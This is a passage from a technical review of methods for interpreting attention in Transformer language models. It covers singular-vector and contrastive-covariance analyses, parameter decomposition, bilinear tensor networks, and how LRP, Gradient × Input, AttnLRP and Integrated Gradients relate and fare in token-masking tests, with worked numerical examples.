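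In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when the assumption holds. They trained a small model to store 20 features in 10 channels, together with a head meant to attend when the query token contains one particular feature and the key token contains another. After training, $\Omega$ had one large singular value, and the two corresponding singular vectors matched the two features.

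They also proved a general result for this setting. If $x_1$ is the query feature and the columns of $X$ are all the features that can occur in the query token, then the left singular vector is

$$u_1 \propto (XX^{\top})^{-1}x_1$$

and the right singular vector has the same form for the key feature. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, $XX^{\top}$ is a multiple of the identity and the match is exact. When they aren't, the singular vector tilts away from the feature. Even with features about as uneven as those they estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity in the small model stayed above 0.75.

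Nobody knows the true features in real language models, so the researchers tested whether a few singular vectors account for most of a head's preference, as they should if singular vectors align with features. In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to reproduce the relative attention of the heads in the name task, and this number fell during training. The pattern disappeared when they rotated the singular vectors at random and kept the singular values, so it doesn't come from a few dominant singular values. The result supports alignment only indirectly, because something else could also make the sum sparse.

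### Contrastive covariances

Singular vectors give directions that a researcher then has to interpret. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, work the other way round, choosing a feature first and then finding the directions that carry it. They pair each query $q$ with one key $k$ that matches it on the feature and another that doesn't, and keep everything else the same. Then they multiply every channel of the query by every channel of the key, average over many examples, and subtract:

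$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q^{\top}k \mid \text{match}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q^{\top}k \mid \text{no match}\right]$$

Suppose queries and keys have two channels, each holding an independent feature that is either 1 or −1. If we choose the first feature, a matching key has the same value as the query in channel 1, so their average product is 1. A non-matching key has the opposite value, so the average is −1. All other products average to zero because the second feature is random. Subtracting the two averages gives $\Delta C = \mathrm{diag}(2, 0)$, which isolates the first channel. In general, the singular vectors of $\Delta C$ span the feature's subspace in the queries and in the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the dimension of this subspace by counting how many of the largest singular values are needed to make up 99% of the sum of squares.

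The first test of the method used a single attention head trained to search through 16 items. Each item had two hidden features and a label, and the head had to find the item whose features matched the query and report its label. The method recovered the correct dimension of both features when the head had enough room to store them without overlap. When the features overlapped, the estimates were wrong. In a head with enough room, swapping two items' coordinates in both feature subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other.

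Lee and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Some heads in these models pick out the items of a requested category from a list. In Llama, each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries) took up one dimension. Swapping coordinates in this five-dimensional subspace moved some attention from an item of the requested category to an item of another category, and had far more effect than the same swap in a random subspace. But some attention stayed on the original item, so the five directions don't contain everything these heads use.

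A second test used prompts that describe nine objects in labelled boxes and end with a question about which box holds one of them. A model can find the box through the object's place in the list or through the word itself. The subspace for order had two or three dimensions, and the subspace for the word had nine or ten. Swapping in either subspace moved part of the attention, and swapping in both moved most of it.

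These subspaces also split the scores. If we project the query onto the order subspace, project what is left onto the word subspace and keep the remainder, the three parts add up to the query. Since the score is linear in the query,

$$s_{qk} = s_{qk}^{\text{order}} + s_{qk}^{\text{word}} + s_{qk}^{\text{rest}}$$

In an example from Llama, the word accounted for more of the scores than the order did. The order part also raised the score of a wrong box, an error we could miss if we looked only at the final weights. If the two subspaces overlap, the one we project onto first gets credit for the shared part. As with components, only differences between keys matter, so a large remainder is harmless if it is the same for every key. The main limitation, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge, is that a researcher has to know which feature to look for.

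### Computations spread over several heads

Methods based on singular vectors and contrastive covariances analyse one head at a time. But a layer can divide a single computation among several heads, so that each head shows only part of it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid this problem by decomposing the weight matrices of a whole layer. Their method, VPD (adversarial parameter decomposition), writes each matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each the product of two vectors, plus a small remainder. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, and the subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular.

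VPD learns the subcomponents through optimization, aiming for the model to use as few of them as possible for each token. The rest should be removable in any combination without changing the prediction. To enforce this, VPD searches during training for the most damaging combination of removals.

Suppose query subcomponent $c$ reads from the residual stream along $v_c$ and writes $u_c^h$ to the query of head $h$, and key subcomponent $c'$ does the same for the key. The score in head $h$ is then a sum over pairs of subcomponents (apart from the small remainder):

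$$s_{qk}^h = \sum_{c,c'} (x_q\cdot v_c)\,\big(u_c^{h\top}R\,u_{c'}^{h}\big)\,(x_k\cdot v_{c'})$$

Here $R$ is the rotation for the distance between the two tokens. The vectors $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ are the same for all heads, so one pair can change the scores of every head in the layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a model with 67 million parameters, four layers and six heads per layer, and decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices. Of the 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 remained in use, and an average token needed 205. In the attention layer they studied most closely, most query and key subcomponents had some weight in every head.

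One head in that layer looked like a typical previous-token head, but others also gave the previous token a lot of attention. The researchers traced this behaviour to one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each active on more than 96% of tokens. In several heads, the pair's effect on the score was strongest for nearby tokens. When the researchers removed query subcomponents one at a time, only removing this one greatly reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing the pair's term from the scores had the same effect in all the heads that attended strongly or moderately to those tokens. Another query subcomponent responds to forms of "to be" and interacts with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one for words such as "there" and "it" that often precede such a verb. Together they detect phrases like "it is" and "there is".

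How far we can trust these parts depends on how well they reproduce the model. The original model had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of 2.71. The error rose to 2.94 with only the subcomponents that VPD marked as needed for each token, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The supposedly unneeded parts were also not always safe to remove. After a 20-step search for the most damaging removals, the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83, and after 160 steps it was 25. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search wouldn't necessarily be desirable, but they agree that the decomposition is not robust to the 160-step search. The evidence for the previous-token pair is fairly strong because they removed the pair and observed the effect. The full list of subcomponents is less certain, and they have yet to show that the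 method works on much larger models.

### Models built for exact decomposition

The difficulties so far come from softmax and the activation functions, which no fixed set of multiplications can reproduce. Some researchers therefore replace them with polynomials. The resulting model is a tensor network, a collection of fixed arrays joined by multiplying and summing over shared indices. Its output is a polynomial in the input, and the weights determine all the coefficients, so nothing needs to be frozen for a particular input.

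For the feed-forward layer, the replacement is small. The gated layers in Llama and Qwen compute $D(\mathrm{swish}(Lx)\odot Rx)$, where $D$, $L$ and $R$ are weight matrices. A bilinear layer leaves out the Swish function:

$$y = D(Lx \odot Rx), \qquad y_c = \sum_{a,b}\Big(\sum_h D_{ch}L_{ha}R_{hb}\Big)x_ax_b$$

The expression in the large brackets is a tensor with three indices that gives the effect of every pair of input channels on every output channel.

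Attention changes more. Bilinear attention has two sets of queries and keys, and it multiplies the two tables of scores entry by entry:

$$A = (Q_1K_1^{\top})\odot(Q_2K_2^{\top})$$

Without a softmax, the rows of $A$ don't have to sum to 1, and the weights can be negative. The weight between two positions depends only on those two positions, so removing a third token doesn't change it. This solves the problem from the start of the section within one layer, where a token with a value of 0 has no contribution and no causal effect. Contribution and causal effect can still differ over several layers, because later layers multiply vectors that already mix several tokens. The polynomial form also doesn't determine how to divide a term like $x_ax_b$ between its two factors.

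Bilinear layers seem to reduce performance only modestly. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant* reports training four language models of about 500 million parameters, with standard or bilinear versions of each part. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more batches of data to reach the same prediction error as the standard one. Nearly all of that increase came from attention, since the bilinear feed-forward layer did about as well as the gated one.

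The comparison is rough because bilinear attention had 10% more parameters and counting batches doesn't account for the faster software available for softmax. The models also normalized their queries and keys, which isn't a polynomial operation, so they weren't strictly tensor networks. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse, which the researcher attributes to settings tuned for softmax at that size. He estimates that bilinear attention is overall between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

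Fixed coefficients make it possible to compare two models without running them on any data. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, define tensor similarity, which extends cosine similarity from vectors to the tensors $S$ and $T$ of two whole networks:

$$\mathrm{sim}(S,T) = \frac{\langle S, T\rangle}{\lVert S\rVert\,\lVert T\rVert}$$

Here $\langle S,T\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Comparing weight matrices directly can be misleading. If $L$ is the $2\times 2$ identity matrix and we swap the layer's two neurons, reordering $R$ and $D$ to match, the layer still computes the same function, but the cosine similarity between the old and new $L$ is 0. The tensor doesn't change, so the tensor similarity is 1.

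The full tensor of a deep model would be impossible to write out. A bilinear attention layer is a polynomial of degree 5 (two queries, two keys and a value), and the bilinear layer after it doubles that to 10, so $N$ blocks have degree up to $10^N$. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use a recursive algorithm that computes the similarity without building the tensor.

Tensor similarity reportedly follows changes during training more closely than existing measures. In one test, researchers trained an image classifier to answer "9" whenever a black diamond appeared in the corner of a picture. Its outputs on normal pictures barely changed, but its tensor similarity to the earlier model fell visibly. The measure shows that two models differ, and sometimes for which outputs, but not why. It also covers all possible inputs, including random strings no user would type, unless researchers weight it toward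 a particular dataset.

Findings about tensor networks may not carry over to the models people use. Supporters reply that a bilinear feed-forward layer differs from the gated layers of current models only in lacking the Swish function. This argument is weaker for attention, because softmax concentrates the weights on a few tokens while bilinear attention spreads them more widely. Supporters also argue that the findings don't have to carry over, because small tensor networks could do specific jobs for which reliability matters more than general ability. This depends on whether people can understand such networks in practice, and researchers haven't yet interpreted a tensor Transformer even as large as GPT-2 small.

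## How the decompositions relate to relevance and gradient methods

The class-projected scores from the whole-model tensor equal those of two older techniques, Gradient × Input and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), if all three hold the same quantities fixed. When the methods give a token different scores, it is usually because they hold different quantities fixed or divide a product differently.

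### From the tensor to Gradient × Input and LRP

Gradient × Input takes the gradient of a logit with respect to a token's vector, multiplies it by that vector channel by channel, and adds up the products. In the frozen forward pass, the final vector at position $i$ is $y_i = \sum_j T_{ij}x_j + b_i$, so the gradient of the logit $e_c \cdot y_i$ with respect to $x_j$ is $T_{ij}^{\top}e_c$. Multiplying by the token's vector gives

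$$x_j \cdot T_{ij}^{\top}e_c = e_c \cdot T_{ij}x_j$$

which is the class-projected score that Atad and colleagues define.

LRP, which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, reaches the same number without mentioning gradients. It calls the logit the relevance of the output and passes it backward one layer at a time. In a linear layer with $z_j = \sum_i z_iw_{ij} + b_j$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it supplied:

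$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, prove layer by layer that LRP matches Gradient × Input when $\varepsilon$ is zero. If the relevance of each of a layer's outputs equals its value times its gradient, $R_j = z_jg_j$, then $z_j$ cancels in the LRP rule, leaving $R_i = z_i\sum_j w_{ij}g_j$. By the chain rule, the sum is the gradient with respect to $z_i$, so the same relation holds one layer down. It holds at the top because the gradient of the logit with respect to itself is 1. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 10, LRP gives them 15 and −5. The neuron's value is 2, so its gradient is 5, and Gradient × Input also gives 15 and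 −5.

A Transformer's other steps are nonlinear, and whether LRP matches the tensor there depends on the rule. For activation functions, LRP uses the identity rule, which passes a neuron's relevance unchanged from its output to its input. Arras and colleagues show that this amounts to freezing the gate $\phi(z)/z$. For attention and normalization, Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022 to treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants. The frozen forward pass also holds the gate, the attention weights and the standard deviation fixed, so this version of LRP produces the same token scores as the tensor. In the two-layer example with a logit of 1.63, both give the tokens scores of 0.19 and 1.44.

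The match holds for the rules, but not for every program that carries the method's name. According to Arras and colleagues, early implementations for Transformers applied the rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the activation functions. The first implementation they know of for a complete Transformer dates from 2023.

Biases and the stabilizer $\varepsilon$ also affect the scores. A bias is part of $z_j$, so it absorbs some of the relevance. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 and the bias contributes 1, then out of a relevance of 5, the inputs receive 3 and 1, and the remaining 1 is not assigned to any token. The tensor's scores fall short of the logit by the same amount. Arras and colleagues suggest setting all biases to zero to check the software, because the scores must then sum exactly to the logit.

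The stabilizer can shrink relevance scores considerably when inputs nearly cancel. Suppose two inputs contribute 3 and −2.9 to a neuron whose relevance equals their sum, 0.1. With $\varepsilon = 0$ the inputs receive scores of 3 and −2.9, but with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ they receive half as much. The gradient version of the linear rule involves no division, so it needs no stabilizer.

Some versions of LRP use other rules for linear layers. One rule, common for image networks, distributes relevance only among the positive contributions, so contributions of 3 and −1 to a neuron with relevance 2 would receive 2 and 0. These scores no longer match the tensor's. Arras and colleagues show that this rule is also Gradient × Input on a modified forward pass, in which the ratio of the total to its positive part is frozen. Many different ways of splitting relevance can therefore be written as Gradient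 × Input on some model with frozen terms.

The third projection of Atad and colleagues therefore adds nothing to LRP with frozen attention for scoring tokens. Their tensor also provides the full matrix for each pair of positions, which LRP never builds. They mention LRP and Gradient × Input as class-specific attribution methods, but their masking tests compare the tensor only with methods that combine attention maps.

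### The frozen gate and the true derivative

Running Gradient × Input on the ordinary model, with nothing frozen, gives different scores. The activation function GELU shows how different they can be:

| Input $z$ | Output | Frozen gate | True derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 1.083 |
| −1 | −0.159 | 0.159 | −0.083 |

At $z = -1$ the two have opposite signs. GELU has its minimum near $z = -0.75$ and rises toward zero as $z$ becomes more negative, so a small increase from $z = -1$ makes the output slightly more negative.

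Suppose that one token supplies +1 to this neuron and another supplies −2. We can compare both methods with the causal effect of each token, which is the neuron's output minus what it would be without that token:

| | Token supplying +1 | Token supplying −2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gate × input | 0.159 | −0.317 | −0.159 |
| True derivative × input | −0.083 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| Causal effect | −0.113 | −1.000 | −1.113 |

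The frozen gate divides the actual output of −0.159 between the tokens. The derivative describes how the output responds to a small change in the inputs, and multiplying it by the inputs gives a total with the wrong sign. Neither predicts the effect of removing a token. The derivative has the right sign only for the first token, and the frozen gate only for the second.

This difference doesn't arise with ReLU, the activation function that replaces negative inputs with zero, because its gate and derivative are both 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Sarpong and Commey list LRP and Gradient × Input as equivalent for ReLU networks without biases, with nothing frozen. In a Transformer, smooth activation functions, softmax and normalization all break this equivalence.

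### Sending relevance through the attention weights

Like the tensor, LRP with frozen attention gives no credit to a token that affects only the attention weights. AttnLRP, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also propagates relevance through those weights.

It works backward through an attention head in three steps. The head's output is $O = AV$, a sum of products of an attention weight and a value. AttnLRP first gives each product its proportional share of the relevance and splits that share in half, between the weight and the value. It then carries the relevance of the weights back through the softmax. If $s_k$ is the score of token $k$ in one row and $A_k$ is its weight, the rule is

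$$R_{s_k} = s_k\Big(R_{A_k} - A_k\sum_m R_{A_m}\Big)$$

Each attention score sums the products of query and key channels, and AttnLRP again splits the relevance of each product equally between the two channels. Relevance then returns from the queries, keys and values to the residual stream through ordinary linear layers. Layer-wise Target Propagation later used the same fractions.

Consider the earlier head whose first token only draws attention away from the second. The scores are $\ln 4$ and 0, the weights 0.8 and 0.2, and the values 0 and 1, so the output is 0.2. Only the second token's product is nonzero. Its relevance of 0.2 splits into 0.1 for the value and 0.1 for the weight. The softmax rule then gives the first token's score

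$$\ln 4 \cdot (0 - 0.8 \cdot 0.1) = -0.111$$

and gives the second token's score zero. Half of the −0.111 goes to the first token's key and half to the query.

The first token's score is now negative, which is the right sign because removing the token raises the output. But the head's relevance now adds up to −0.011 instead of 0.2. The softmax rule is Gradient × Input for that layer, and it doesn't conserve relevance. Arras and colleagues report that the rule's designers justify this by pointing out that softmax produces nonzero weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output resembles a bias.

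Because of the factor $s_k$, how AttnLRP divides relevance between the scores depends on their absolute level, which has no effect on the output. For example, subtracting $\ln 4$ from both scores leaves the weights and the output unchanged. The scores are then 0 and $-\ln 4$, and the rule gives −0.111 to the second token's score and nothing to the first.

Arras and colleagues show that AttnLRP is itself a modified Gradient × Input. To split a product $ab$ in half, the software computes

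$$\tfrac12\,ab + \left[\tfrac12\,ab\right]_{\text{frozen}}$$

The value is still $ab$, but each factor's gradient is half as large, so each factor receives half of the relevance. This was also faster than the existing toolbox, which computes relevance explicitly at every layer. The speedup was a factor of 1.8 to 2.0 on BERT-base and 1.5 to 1.6 on a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters.

### Relevance for positions

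A model also needs information about the order of its tokens. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier versions of LRP lose the relevance of this information. Their own version treats each input as a token paired with its position and scores both.

Some models, including BERT, add a learned position vector to each token vector before the first layer. The linear rule applies directly to this sum. If the word supplies 3 and the position supplies 1 to a channel with relevance 8, the word receives 6 and the position receives 2. Counting only the word's share would lose the 2. The tensor includes the position's share if we take $x_j$ to be the sum of the two vectors, but it doesn't show the two shares separately.

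In models that rotate their queries and keys, such as Llama, position affects only the attention weights, so any method that freezes those weights assigns position no relevance. Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP, which already propagates relevance to the rotated queries and keys. At each position, they assign half of the queries' relevance and half of the keys' to the rotation. They collect these amounts separately for each layer, and the final score sums only the positive parts of the word and position relevance. Dropping the negative parts breaks completeness, which was part of the argument for including positions.

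The combined scores did better than AttnLRP in most tests. When the task was to separate an object in an image from its background, the overlap with the object's true outline rose from 50.1% to 51.4% for the largest of three models and from 52.9% to 55.9% for the smallest. But much of the gain may come from the way the scores are added up. Without the positive-only sums across layers, the method did worse than AttnLRP on three of four measures in a masking test with Llama 2 7B, so it is hard to tell how much the relevance of positions contributes by itself.

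### Averaging gradients and weighting attention by gradients

Integrated Gradients freezes nothing. With $x'$ as the reference point, or baseline, its formula is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, where $x'$ is the baseline. For a single neuron with a baseline of zero, they match the scores from freezing the gate. For a whole Transformer the two sets of scores differ, because the attention weights and normalization scales also change between the baseline and the input.

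The split depends on the baseline, as the earlier product of two factors showed. Common choices, according to Sarpong and Commey, are zeros, the average input, random training examples and altered inputs, such as a blurred image or a paraphrased sentence. Most applications have no known answers to tune this choice against, which is one reason Arras and colleagues left the method out of their comparison.

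Normalization makes the zero baseline particularly awkward. If we scale a vector up from zero, its normalized version reaches almost its full size immediately and then hardly changes, so nearly all of that layer's integral comes from a tiny part of the path near the baseline, where the vectors are too small to resemble those of real tokens.

Hila Chefer and colleagues took a different route in 2021 by combining gradients with rollout. They weight each head's attention matrix by the gradient of the target logit, set negative gradients to zero, average over heads and add the identity matrix for the residual stream:

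$$\bar A = I + \mathrm{mean}_h\big((\nabla A_h)^{+} \odot A_h\big)$$

They then multiply these matrices across layers. Unlike ordinary rollout, the result depends on the class.

The gradient restores the value-output map that rollout omits. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the head's output at position $i$, the gradient with respect to the weight $A_h[i,j]$ is $g_i \cdot x_jW_h$. Multiplying by the weight gives

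$$A_h[i,j]\,\nabla A_h[i,j] = g_i \cdot \big(A_h[i,j]\,x_jW_h\big)$$

The product is therefore the token's contribution vector from the first kind of decomposition, projected onto the direction that matters for the logit. The later steps lose this precision, so the scores don't add up to the logit. Clipping prevents two heads with contributions of 2 and −2 from cancelling. Multiplying the matrices counts the effect of later layers again, because the gradient at an early layer already includes it.

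In *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, Cui, Fan and Chen (2026) removed the clipping. In pictures with two kinds of animal, the signed version gave positive scores to the target animal and negative scores to the other, while the clipped version often gave both some positive score. The signed version worked poorly in pictures with a single object, and they had to bring in a second class for comparison, so the sign is informative mainly when there is a competing class.

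### Does the order of multiplication matter?

AttnLRP's half-split rule has a weakness that a product of three numbers is enough to show. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, use $y = x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4. A program can multiply the first two numbers first or the last two first, and the output is 24 either way. The relevance is not the same:

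| Order of multiplication | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| $x_1\,(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 |

In the first order, $x_3$ gets half of the 24 and the other two share the rest, while in the second, $x_1$ gets half. This difference violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks computing the same function receive the same explanation. Integrated Gradients satisfies the requirement because it uses only the function's gradients. With a baseline of zero, it gives each number 8 in either order. Leave-one-out, which scores each input by the causal effect of removing it, also satisfies the requirement, since setting any of the three numbers to zero changes the output by 24 in either order.

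You et al. also tested for this problem in small networks that classify handwritten digits with linear attention, which has no softmax. Without the softmax, $(QK^{\top})V$ and $Q(K^{\top}V)$ are equal, so they could build two networks that had the same weights and computed the same function but multiplied the matrices in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other, and their correlation with leave-one-out was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but these had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can be invariant to the order of multiplication and still disagree with causal effects.

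A standard Transformer has a softmax between the two multiplications, so nobody can reorder them in this way. For that case, You and colleagues compared AttnLRP with LRP that freezes the attention weights, which they call CP-LRP. They used versions of BERT trained to recognize positive and negative reviews, and measured how well each method's token scores correlated with leave-one-out:

| Method | Short reviews (SST) | Long reviews (IMDB) |
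|---|---|---|
| LRP with frozen attention (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 |

The result for short reviews is surprising because removing a token changes the attention weights, and frozen attention does not account for this change. One explanation from You and colleagues is that the softmax rule uses a local slope, which can poorly predict the effect of removing a token entirely. They also suggest that softmax spreads relevance evenly when all scores are close to zero, but this doesn't fit their printed rule, which multiplies by the score and so passes back almost no relevance in that case.

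They then froze the attention weights in only some of the layers. On short reviews, freezing the last six gave a correlation of 0.55, slightly better than freezing all twelve. They conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and late layers. The results on long reviews support this less well. Freezing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best correlations, around 0.30, came from freezing the first seven to nine. The evidence also covers only one kind of model and two datasets, and even the best correlation leaves most of the variation in causal effects unexplained.

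The objection about order does not apply to frozen decompositions. If we freeze $x_1$ and $x_2$, the function becomes $6x_3$, and $x_3$ receives all 24 whichever product the program computes first. But the function does not determine which factors to freeze, and freezing $x_2$ and $x_3$ instead gives all 24 to $x_1$. Either choice gives the frozen factors nothing, whereas the half-split rule gives every factor a share.

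Nor are frozen decompositions implementation invariant in general. A network can compute a product with attention, or it can use neurons that square their input:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14\left[(x_1+x_2)^2 - (x_1-x_2)^2\right]$$

For inputs of 2 and 3, treating $x_1$ as a frozen attention weight attributes 0 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$. Freezing the gates of the squaring neurons, as the tensor does with any activation function, attributes 3 to each. The function and the output are the same in both cases, and both decompositions are complete. In a standard Transformer, the attention weights are a natural candidate for freezing because they form a separate matrix and the head carries the values. This is a reason for the convention, but it depends on how the model was built rather than on the function it computes.

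The main methods compare as follows. "Class-specific" means that the scores change with the class or next token being explained. The numbers of passes don't account for storing intermediate results.

| Method | What it holds fixed | What the scores add up to | Signed? | Class-specific? | Passes through the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-projected tensor score, or LRP with frozen attention | Attention weights, normalization scales, activation gates | The logit, apart from biases | Yes | Yes | One forward, one backward |
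| ALTI-Logit | Attention weights, normalization scales | The logit, apart from biases and the direct contributions of feed-forward layers | Yes | Yes | Two forward |
| AttnLRP | Normalization scales, activation gates, half of each product | Not the logit, because of the softmax rule | Yes | Yes | One forward, one backward |
| AttnLRP with positions | The same as AttnLRP | Nothing in particular | No | Yes | One forward, one backward |
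| Gradient × Input on the ordinary model | Nothing | Nothing in particular | Yes | Yes | One forward, one backward |
| Integrated Gradients | Nothing, but it needs a baseline and a path | The logit minus the baseline's logit | Yes | Yes | One forward and one backward for each point on the path |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | Nothing | Nothing in particular | No | Yes | One forward, one backward |
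| Rollout | Attention weights | 1 for each output position | No | No | One forward |

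## Tests that mask input tokens

AttnLRP and LRP with frozen attention can rank the same tokens differently, and completeness doesn't show which ranking is right. Researchers therefore compare the rankings with causal effects, usually by masking tokens in order of their scores and running the model again.

### Two orders of masking

The test masks the highest-ranked token first, then the next one as well, and so on, recording the output after each step. A second run starts from the lowest-ranked token. If the ranking is faithful, the output should collapse early in the first run and hold up for a long time in the second. Suppose a prompt has four tokens and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8:

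| Tokens masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked first | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lowest-ranked first | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If we join the points with straight lines and let the horizontal axis run from 0 to 1, the areas under the curves are 0.26 and 0.61. The difference of 0.35 is a single score for the ranking, and a random ranking scores about zero on average.

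Two other common measures each use a single point on the same curves. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop in probability after masking the top K% of tokens, and *sufficiency* is the drop when only the top K% remain. For K = 25, comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Keeping only the top token means masking the other three, so sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The term "sufficiency" is confusing because a low score means the remaining tokens suffice.

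ALTI and DecompX both did well in early tests of this kind on text classifiers. In 2022, Ferrando and colleagues reported that ALTI gave more faithful explanations than gradient methods. In 2023, Modarressi and colleagues reported that DecompX outperformed both gradient methods and earlier vector-based methods.

### The whole-model tensor on classifiers

Atad and colleagues tested their tensor by masking up to 30% of the input tokens, or 38 in their 128-token texts, starting with the highest-ranked. They describe the area under the resulting curve as a summary of the model's accuracy, but their figures and tables report the mean squared change in the last hidden state, which is the final vector at the position where the model makes its prediction. A larger area is therefore better.

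The masking tests compared the tensor with eight baselines. Each baseline uses one of four kinds of map within a layer, and either multiplies the maps across layers, as rollout does, or averages them. The four kinds are raw attention, attention weighted by vector lengths, that weighted attention with the residual stream and the first normalization included, and GlobEnc, which adds the second normalization.

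The models were DeiT, an image Transformer that classifies ImageNet photographs, and several models for classifying film reviews:

| Model | Tensor, input and output vectors | Tensor, norm | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Base | above 0.82 | 0.66 | below 0.6 |
| BERT-base | above 0.158 | 0.101 | below 0.09 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.077 |
| Gemma3-270M | 0.049 | 0.029 | 0.024 |

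Scores are comparable only within a row, because the size of the hidden vectors differs between models. Results for a smaller DeiT and for RoBERTa followed the same pattern.

The tensor clearly outperformed the baselines, but the comparison doesn't show why. The tensor includes the feed-forward layers and keeps every channel between layers, while the baselines do neither. DecompX does both and would have been a useful baseline, but it wasn't included. In the three text models, most of the advantage came from projecting the tensor onto the actual input and output vectors. The tensor's norm, which ignores the token's own vector, did only slightly better than the best baseline.

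The measure also suits that projection particularly well, because the projected score shows how much a token contributes along the model's final vector, and the test measures how far that vector moves. None of the baselines uses the final vector.

A large change in the hidden state may leave the prediction unchanged. Suppose, ignoring normalization, that the final vector is $(2, 1)$ and the readout vectors of two classes are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so the first class's logit is higher by 1. If masking one token moves the vector to $(5, 4)$, the mean squared change is 9, but the probabilities stay the same because the logits still differ by 1. If masking another token moves the vector to $(1, 2)$, the mean squared change is only 1, but the model now predicts the second class. The hidden-state measure would therefore give the first token nine times the score of the second, even though only masking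 the second changes the prediction.

The baselines also included no LRP or gradient method. In the abstract of the published paper (July 2026), Atad and colleagues claim only that the tensor gives richer representations than previous methods of aggregating attention. The results for classifiers support this claim.

### Predicting the next token

The advantage disappears in models that predict the next token. For these, Atad and colleagues used passages from Wikipedia and added a second measure, the absolute change in the probability of the token that the model originally predicted. The table gives the best score in each group of methods:

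| Model | Measure | Tensor | Average over layers | Rollout over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | Hidden state | 3.708 | 3.708 | 0.306 |
| Pythia-1B | Probability | 0.147 | 0.148 | 0.044 |
| Pico-570M | Hidden state | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.090 |
| Pico-570M | Probability | 0.129 | 0.129 | 0.067 |
| Phi-1.5 | Hidden state | 0.892 | 0.934 | 0.079 |
| Phi-1.5 | Probability | 0.143 | 0.144 | 0.028 |

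The tensor ties with the best average in two rows and falls slightly behind in the other four. Atad and colleagues call these results less conclusive but write that their method consistently achieved the top or second-best score. The one exception in their preprint's table is Phi-1.5, where two averages changed the hidden state more than the tensor did, with scores of 0.934 and 0.905 against 0.892.

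The best averages use vector lengths. Averaging the raw attention matrices still comes close to the tensor on Pythia's probability measure (0.141 compared with 0.147), even though it ignores the value-output maps and the feed-forward layers.

Atad and colleagues suggest that these models mainly use nearby tokens, which would make masking tests less informative. If the last few words largely determine the next one, any ranking that puts them near the top will score well. A ranking by distance from the end of the text would have tested this directly, but they report neither that ranking nor a random one.

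The same explanation may account for rollout's poor scores. In a model that works from left to right, the first position can attend only to itself, so rollout can move weight to that position but never away from it. If a text has two tokens and the second position divides its attention equally between them in every layer, that position keeps three quarters of its weight per layer once the residual stream is mixed in. After the 16 layers of Pythia-1B, the second token has only $0.75^{16}$, or 1%, of the weight, and the first has 99%. Averaging the same matrices would leave 75% on the second token. Rollout therefore tends to favour the start of the text, which often matters least for the next word.

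Gemma3-270M also processes text from left to right, but the tensor did much better than the averages for this model. Atad and colleagues had trained it to classify reviews, where a decisive word can appear anywhere. This suggests that the task matters more than the direction of processing, though one small model is weak evidence.

The three ways of reducing the tensor to token scores also performed almost equally on the next-token models, with probability scores that differed by at most 0.002 within each model. But the methods can disagree widely about a token. In the earlier two-layer example, the norm gave the first token 84% of the total score and the class projection gave it 12%. A test that rates them almost equally can't show which one explains the prediction.

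### Factual prompts and misleading words

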